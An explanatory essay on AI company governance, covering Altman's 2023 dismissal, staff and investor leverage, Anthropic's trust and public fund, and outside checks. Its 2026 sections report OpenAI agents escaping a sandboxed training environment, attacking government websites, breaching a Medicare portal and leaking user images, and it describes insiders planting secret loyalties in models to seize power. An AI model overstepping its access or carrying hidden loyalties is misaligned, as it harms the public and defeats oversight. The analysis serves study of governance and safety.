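DeepMind's staff could still hurt Google by leaving or losing motivation. Axios reports that the change came after a wave of employee protests and the departure of several top researchers to competitors. Some people at the company partly blamed low morale for a model being months late. No public evidence suggests that DeepMind gained any more independence from this pressure, perhaps because Google is large enough to survive losing many good researchers.

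Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, got a different legal structure by leaving. He and three colleagues announced a new public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop, in the same week that Hassabis stepped aside. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. But Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power, so the founders will still depend heavily on Google even though they left to gain more freedom.

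### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their legal position was very strong. The non-profit governed the whole organisation, shareholders had no vote over its directors, and the three independent directors owned no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted. A year earlier, Altman had written in a draft reply to Musk that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

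The board's public reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Toner later testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

Much of the board's information came from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. He testified that the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots supporting his complaints. On the first page of the resulting memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Marketing AI Institute reports that the memo ran to 52 pages and that he hid it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". To learn about its chief executive, the board relied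 on a senior colleague who was willing to go behind his back.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft had announced that it was hiring the two men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America, and it promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. The threat was believable because employees could follow Altman without losing their salaries, and Microsoft already owned the computers OpenAI used. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

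The employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion previously. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for about $2.8 million. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that after the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, three months after Altman's return.

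Altman got his job back four days after losing it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever had signed the letter supporting Altman, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors' side won some concessions: Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review.

### What the review and later testimony added

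The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman. It found that the board had acted because it lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner had also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the dismissal was about trust rather than AI safety, according to Fortune (2023).

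WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without warning important employees and partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They did not expect the removal to destabilise the company. Altman testified that they gave him little justification beyond the charge that he was not forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). The directors also failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. They had the power to remove Altman, but they needed the cooperation of these staff to make the removal last, and had explained very little to them.

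WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That clears him only in part, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct does not require it. The review's independence was also limited. A committee of the new board, whose members owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, hired the firm and released only a summary of the findings. After reading the findings, the board declared full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

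Witnesses still disagree about parts of the story. Sutskever recalled that other directors had favoured merging OpenAI with Anthropic during the crisis, but Toner has publicly disputed this. Altman has said he was going to accept his dismissal until others fought back. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #16* that an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker* gives a different picture.

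### Did it matter that Altman owned no shares?

Altman's lack of equity probably made him harder to remove. A dismissed chief executive normally forfeits any unvested shares, so a board can offer to let them vest in exchange for a quiet exit. Altman had no shares for OpenAI's directors to offer or withhold. If he had owned 7% of the company, worth $5.6 billion at the $80 billion valuation, leading the staff to Microsoft would have wiped out most of his own fortune. Because he owned nothing, he could threaten to leave at almost no financial cost to himself.

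His lack of a financial interest also did little to make the rest of the company disinterested. Employees and investors owned most of the equity, and many of them believed its value depended on him. A leader with no financial interest can therefore still have the backing of hundreds of people with a great deal of money at stake.

The independent directors owned no shares either. As the design intended, this left them free to make a decision that could have cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars. It may also have made it harder for them to foresee how people with their savings in the company would react.

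The settlement preserved large fortunes, including that of Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. By the 2026 trial, OpenAI was worth about $850 billion, and Sutskever's $7 billion stake made him one of its largest known individual shareholders, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The stake is not evidence of why he changed sides in 2023, and the reason he has given has nothing to do with money.

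### Do staff and partners hold the real power?

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI guarded against its shareholders but not against its researchers and Microsoft, which could explain what happened in 2023. A young AI company rarely has the cash to pay for scarce staff and computing power, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity. The researchers and suppliers then want profit as much as any shareholder does, but unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".

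Equity also changes how much risk these people want the company to take. Suppose a rushed product has a 60% chance of tripling a company's value and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. An employee without shares gains nothing if the product succeeds and loses their job if it fails. An employee with $2 million in shares would end up with $3.6 million on average, and losing the job matters little to an AI researcher whom competitors are eager to hire.

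The three disputes support this argument to different degrees.

| Dispute | Who had the legal power to decide | What others could withhold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Nobody alone, because the founders had to agree | Musk's donations and the researchers' work | Musk did not get control, and OpenAI lost his money |
| DeepMind, after 2014 | Google | The founders' and researchers' work | Google kept control |
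| OpenAI, 2023 | The non-profit's board | The employees' work and Microsoft's computing power | Altman returned and three directors left |

The argument fits 2023 best, though *Amoral Drift* presents its account of that week as speculation. The evidence from 2017 is mixed. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of equity had kept them from challenging Musk sooner, but they did challenge him and offered to give up the equity. Within two years, OpenAI's need for computing power pushed it towards outside investors, as expected if the argument is right.

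*Amoral Drift* calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent" at private AI companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, that is partly because those companies had already restrained their shareholders. DeepMind was different because its founders had not restrained Google, an ordinary owner with full voting control. Google refused to give up that control and overruled the founders without needing the support of their staff.

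OpenAI's employees may have been following a leader they trusted rather than protecting their shares. The board had explained the dismissal badly, so even an employee who cared only about the mission could have concluded that it was about to destroy the organisation for no clear reason. Both loyalty and money gave employees reason to sign the letter, so the signatures cannot show which mattered more. If the dismissal had nothing to do with product safety, as WilmerHale found, the staff never had to choose between safety and profit. They might act differently if a board dismissed a chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result and published the evidence the same day.

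Some outsiders have also influenced OpenAI without owning equity or supplying anything it needs. In 2025 the company dropped its plan to end non-profit control while two state attorneys general were reviewing it. Employees could not pressure the attorneys general by threatening to resign. But the plan was a legal restructuring, which needed time and the attorneys general's acquiescence. Neither has tried to remove a leader of an AI company or to stop a product.

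The reply weakens the claim that staff and partners will always pull a company towards profit, but not the more modest claim that a board cannot govern an AI company for long against the wishes of nearly all its researchers and its main supplier of computing power. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, went further and concluded that no corporate governance mechanism can keep a company from straying from its social purpose, according to ProMarket (2025).

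*Amoral Drift* suggests ways to change the incentives of staff and other shareholders. A company could pay its staff in shares whose number depends on safety, with more after three years without accidents and fewer if something goes wrong. Somebody would have to measure safety, though, and a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate the results. Three years is also too short to catch a danger that takes ten to appear. Another option is debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders, including staff, would then see their stakes diluted if they pressed the company into changing course. But a company that needs tens of billions of dollars would have difficulty finding enough investors willing to lend on those terms.

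### Has anyone at Anthropic overruled management?

There is no public record of an Anthropic trustee or director overruling the company's managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had little time to use its full power. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board only in February 2026, and one of the trust's four seats became vacant that May.

The silence has several possible explanations. Managers and trustees may have agreed. Managers may have dropped some plans because they expected the trustees to object, in which case the trust would be working well with no visible sign of it. Or the trustees may have had doubts but not voiced them, because they lacked information or thought they would lose.

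A disagreement could also have stayed private. The public learned of the delays that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had requested only because the committee's chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees have not faced similar questions at a trial.

The lack of public clashes is only slight evidence that the trust is weak, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a strong trust would clash publicly with managers in 10% of years, and a weak one in 2%. If the trust initially seems equally likely to be strong or weak, the chance that it is weak rises to 52% after one year without a public clash, and to only 60% after five.

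OpenAI's board went almost eight years without publicly dismissing a chief executive, and outsiders could learn very little from those years about what would happen when it did.

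## How decisions by a few people affect everyone else

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable AI models, decided what to fix, and resumed training once it was satisfied with the fixes. No government ordered the pause, and the people at risk from the models had no say in when it began or ended.

### Three decisions from 2026

The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, reached a public chatbot while training on search problems. The training environment should have had no internet access, but the agent got through a gap in the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI had written a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case had "assumed that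 the model could not access the live internet".

OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its strongest models. The wider halt became public on 25 September and lasted until 1 October. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had the power to order a halt, but OpenAI presented this one as the company's own decision. OpenAI also set its own test for restarting, which was to be "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

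The company lost time, but outsiders had borne much of the risk. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that earlier incidents included cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

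On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do that work "as a private company". In June he had reportedly been holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the expected date had been 2027 for months while the explanation kept changing. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety is the real reason.

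Staff and investors own nearly three-quarters of OpenAI and have to wait longer to sell their shares on an exchange. They cannot directly force a listing, because the Foundation appoints the board. Altman has almost no stake, so the wait costs him very little.

OpenAI's delay in listing on the stock market affects the public in two opposite ways. The company avoids daily pressure from the market, which could make it easier to hold back a product. But it also avoids the disclosures that a listed company must make, and its shareholders need a far larger stake to sue over the mission than they would after a listing.

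The release of OpenAI's Astra model posed a more immediate danger. In August, after Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the 2025 version, a model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. A group of staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

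Releasing a model like Astra can make other people safer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues that defenders have a limited period to repair their systems with advanced AI before attackers have equally powerful tools. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI also added monitoring of everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and a compulsory test of its behaviour before wider use by staff. A hospital with old software could still be worse off, because attackers may get the model before the hospital has repaired anything. The hospital had no part in the decision to release the model, and it cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use OpenAI's products.

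OpenAI's change to its safety limit is also open to dispute because its own model was approaching that limit at the time. The company may have been learning from experience or making room for a product. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which suggests that OpenAI did more than loosen its rules. But the people who decided what "safe enough" meant worked for the same company as the people who wanted to release Astra.

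### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even a leader with good intentions can be wrong. A company that releases a flawed product can usually repair it and compensate its customers. An AI company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot undo an attack the model has already carried out or recover a copy that someone has stolen. If an error is serious enough, nobody might be able to correct it.

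The danger grows when the people who check a decision share the assumptions of those who made it. Suppose a company's reviewers and an outside team each miss one dangerous flaw in five. If their errors are independent, only one flaw in 25 will get past both. But if the outside team accepts the company's word that a model cannot reach the internet, it will miss the same flaws as the company.

Secrecy makes errors last longer for a similar reason. Kahn reports that in the week of the September escape, the research organisation Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Transluce also said that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either claim. Outsiders can sometimes detect what a company has missed or not disclosed, but they are much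 more likely to do so if they can see its records.

### Values that few people share

Better information would not settle every dispute, because people who agree on the facts can still want different things. Some would accept a higher chance of disaster to get new medicines ten years earlier, while others would wait. The leaders of a few companies are making that choice for both groups.

AI companies' plans for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, are the clearest case of a few people making decisions that affect everyone else. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company should not pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as making such self-improvement its core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Neither company needs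 the agreement of people who don't want anyone to build such systems.

Companies also decide who may use a model and what it will refuse to do. Popular AI argues that how a small group decides these questions may shape Claude for years, and that buying shares or a subscription does little to change who is in that group. Anthropic's trustees advise its leaders on "critical decisions" about AI's risks and effects on society, but the public doesn't choose the trustees either.

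Competition only partly solves this problem. A customer who dislikes one company's rules can use another model, and founders who refuse a profitable but harmful use may represent the public better than investors would. But switching models doesn't reduce the risks that every company imposes on everyone.

### Deliberate seizures of power

A leader could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove an old protection against this. Anyone trying to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

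They describe three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them alone.
- Insiders could give a model a secret loyalty. If a government then used the model in its armed forces, it might pass every ordinary test and still serve the people who had tampered with it.
- A few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves, and use them to plan, persuade or attack far better than anyone trying to stop them.

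The danger extends beyond companies, because heads of state could use the same methods. But company insiders have an unusual opportunity, because they train the models and see new abilities first.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought Altman back by threatening to leave. Staff could also use that threat to stop a leader who was breaking the law, but it would be much weaker if AI did most of the research. According to Lehane, OpenAI's agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

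The argument depends on AI that is much more capable and reliable than today's systems, and it is not evidence that any company's leaders intend to seize power. Many of the suggested precautions are worth taking anyway, including training models to refuse to help with a coup even when the request comes from inside the company, having outsiders test models for secret loyalties, and making sure no individual can use the strongest models unobserved. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a company might also be slow to notice an insider's misuse.

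Financial stakes matter very little when someone hopes to control a country, because a fall in the company's share price will not deter them, whether they own 2% of it or half.

### More companies can mean less caution

Having more AI companies may reduce the danger of a few people controlling AI, but it increases some other risks, because one reckless company can harm everyone.

Suppose each of *n* companies has a chance *p* of taking a reckless step, such as releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

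**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With five companies and a 10% chance for each, the chance that it happens at one or more of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table uses the same formula with other invented figures.

| Situation | Chance for each company | Chance that at least one is reckless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 10% | 10% |
| Two companies | 10% | 19% |
| Five companies | 10% | 41% |
| Ten companies | 10% | 65% |
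| Five companies in a closer race | 15% | 56% |
| Five companies, with a check that stops half of all reckless steps | 5% | 23% |

If five companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a single company would need a chance more than four times as high to be more dangerous than all five together. For the five together to be as safe as one company with a 10% chance, each would have to reduce its own chance to about 2%.

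This can happen even when the companies mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call a related problem *The Unilateralist's Curse*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everybody, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to act first. The more people who can act, the more likely one of them has made a large error.

Real companies do not decide independently. If all five used the same test and made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one would be reckless would stay at 10%. Competition could raise that chance by making each company less careful than it would be alone. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back by itself can lose ground to its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

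Events in 2026 partly support this. When OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, since it had not had the same accident, but its response shows that one company's caution does not bind the rest. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also lists Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic's growth weakened in the third quarter, and a company losing customers to a rival has more reason to hurry.

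Monopoly looks much less safe under this calculation when the danger is a seizure of power. If five leaders have similar advanced AI systems, four could resist an attempt by the fifth, but a leader with the only such system would have no equal rival. Having several companies also lets researchers who resign in protest work elsewhere, and lets the public compare the companies' safety records. Concentration therefore helps only if the few people in charge are careful and someone outside can check them.

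A shared rule could make several companies more cautious without merging them. OpenAI has proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards work before passing the next limit, and the first test would be how well people can monitor a model. Whether the rule would restrain any company depends on where the first limit is set and what a company must do to pass, and the proposal leaves both open.

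### Who decides where the money goes

The same few people will also direct a large amount of charitable money. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Based on the fully diluted share count from June, that would be about 3.4 billion shares, worth $280 billion at the IPO price.

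The founders' pledges account for about 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the Public Benefit Fund adds 5. Most of the other 7 presumably come from employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme.

Each founder chooses who receives their gifts. The pledge is voluntary and names no causes, so a founder could pay for malaria treatment, AI safety research or a new university. Where Amodei has put shares into donor-advised funds, the charities that run those funds have the final legal say, but they usually follow donors' advice.

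The Public Benefit Fund holds about 847 million non-voting shares. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns entirely, rather than a charity. Anthropic chose this structure for flexibility, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The Fund could make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's stock for lobbying or political donations, but this does not restrict what the company or its founders do with other money.

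Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Because Anthropic owns the Fund, it has the final say unless the Fund's rules give it to someone else. If they don't, Anthropic's board, or managers acting for it, would choose the recipients. State attorneys general supervise charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, which has nearly $200 billion, but they would probably have much less authority over money that still belongs to an ordinary subsidiary.

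The board also decides how large the Fund becomes. It may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic reaches $3 trillion. If each 50% is measured from the baseline, that is four steps, and the Fund could have 13% of the company, worth $390 billion before dilution. If each 50% is measured from the previous step, that is two steps, and the Fund could have 9%, worth $270 billion. The board could also choose to add nothing.

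This is generous compared with what most companies give away. But it also gives people hoping for grants a reason to want Anthropic to grow, and board members deciding whether to delay a model can tell themselves that a higher share price would help the public.

The conflict is strongest for groups that study AI safety. Just 1% of the $280 billion would pay 1,000 safety researchers $280,000 a year for ten years, and much useful work might not happen without such money. But a group that expects its next grant from Anthropic's founders has a reason to soften a report on Anthropic, even if no founder asks it to.

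Donors can also shape a field without influencing anyone's conclusions. Suppose one group wants to make advanced AI safer and another wants to ban it. If only the first gets funding, it can hire 50 people while the second has three, and journalists and legislators will hear far more from the first. The debate would then lean towards the donors' view even if every researcher were honest.

A group can protect its independence by refusing the money, as the evaluator METR does, but it then has to compete for staff with groups that accept the money. Donors could reduce the problem by committing money for several years and letting people with no connection to the company choose the recipients. They could also sell the stock before making the grants, because a safety group that holds Anthropic shares loses money if its findings alarm investors.

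### What evaluators can compel

Outside checks on these decisions differ greatly in what they can force a company to do. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, can learn a great deal but cannot block a company's decisions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

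An evaluator with this access could have questioned OpenAI's assumption about the internet before 20 September. It could also tell the public if managers ignored a warning, which would give them more reason to act on it. But the access comes from an agreement with the company, and an evaluator who wants the agreement renewed has a reason to stay on good terms. Transluce was an outsider when it reported its suspicions about OpenAI's agents. It can now see more, but it could lose that access if relations with the company soured.

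### What state laws can compel

State laws give companies less choice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require companies with annual revenue above $500 million to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

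| Check | What it can make a company do | Can it stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Only what the company has agreed to | No |
| California's law | Publish safety rules and report incidents | No |
| New York's law, from 2027 | Publish safety rules and report incidents faster | No |
| Illinois's law, audits from 2028 | Submit to an independent audit every year | No |
| Amodei's proposals, if Congress passed them | Accept outside testing and wait between models | Yes, at the training stage |

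Disclosure laws still let companies write most of their own safety rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices meet California's law and a European Union code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). California requires a company to publish and justify any major change to its safety rules, so OpenAI cannot make one in secret, but the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

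The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a public violation would probably matter more than the fine.

None of these laws would have ensured that Australia heard promptly about the Medicare breach, because they require reports to American states. Lehane supports a duty to notify the affected organisation when a model breaks through its security and gets into protected systems. He also wants compulsory federal rules, and admits that the leading companies "largely set their own rules" at present. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the company's pause, went further and argued that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. This idea also has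 limits, since OpenAI already had a safety case before the September accident and one of its main assumptions was false. The document would be a much stronger check if an independent reader had the power to reject it.

### Amodei's proposals and the objections

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

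A company that builds such a model every six months would take 18 months to build three. A 90-day wait after each would extend that to about 27 months. This is a substantial delay, but three months could still be too short for evaluators to learn how a new kind of system behaves.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new company cannot. Limiting the rules to the few developers with the most capable models, as Lehane suggests, would reduce the problem, but a challenger would still face the full cost of complying as it caught up.

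A different objection, which follows from the fear of coups, is that a government able to block any company's training could use that power to favour its friends or to reserve the strongest AI for itself. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and defend them in court would make this abuse harder, but it could slow the response to a real emergency.

For now the main obstacle is political. After agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Without a law, Amodei's proposals are not binding. Anthropic accepts the evaluators but has committed to the waiting periods only if its competitors do the same.

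### Seats for workers and the public

Anthropic has pointed out that ordinary company law gives workers and the public no say over directors. One response is to give both groups seats on the board.

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff choose half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, though the chair, usually from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. American AI companies have no equivalent. More than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but their employers were free to ignore it. Stan reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The warning spread widely, but someone who resigns gives up any influence inside the company.

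Worker directors would know far more about the models than most outsiders. But many staff own stock, so worker directors would imperfectly represent people who own none.

The public could have a more direct role. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a small model on the results. The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into working instructions for a model. But Anthropic chose the question, the participants and what to do with the answers, and nothing obliged it to use the answers in its products. A public panel would have real power only if a law or the company's charter made its decisions binding, for instance by requiring the panel's consent before the company raised its limit on acceptable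 risk.
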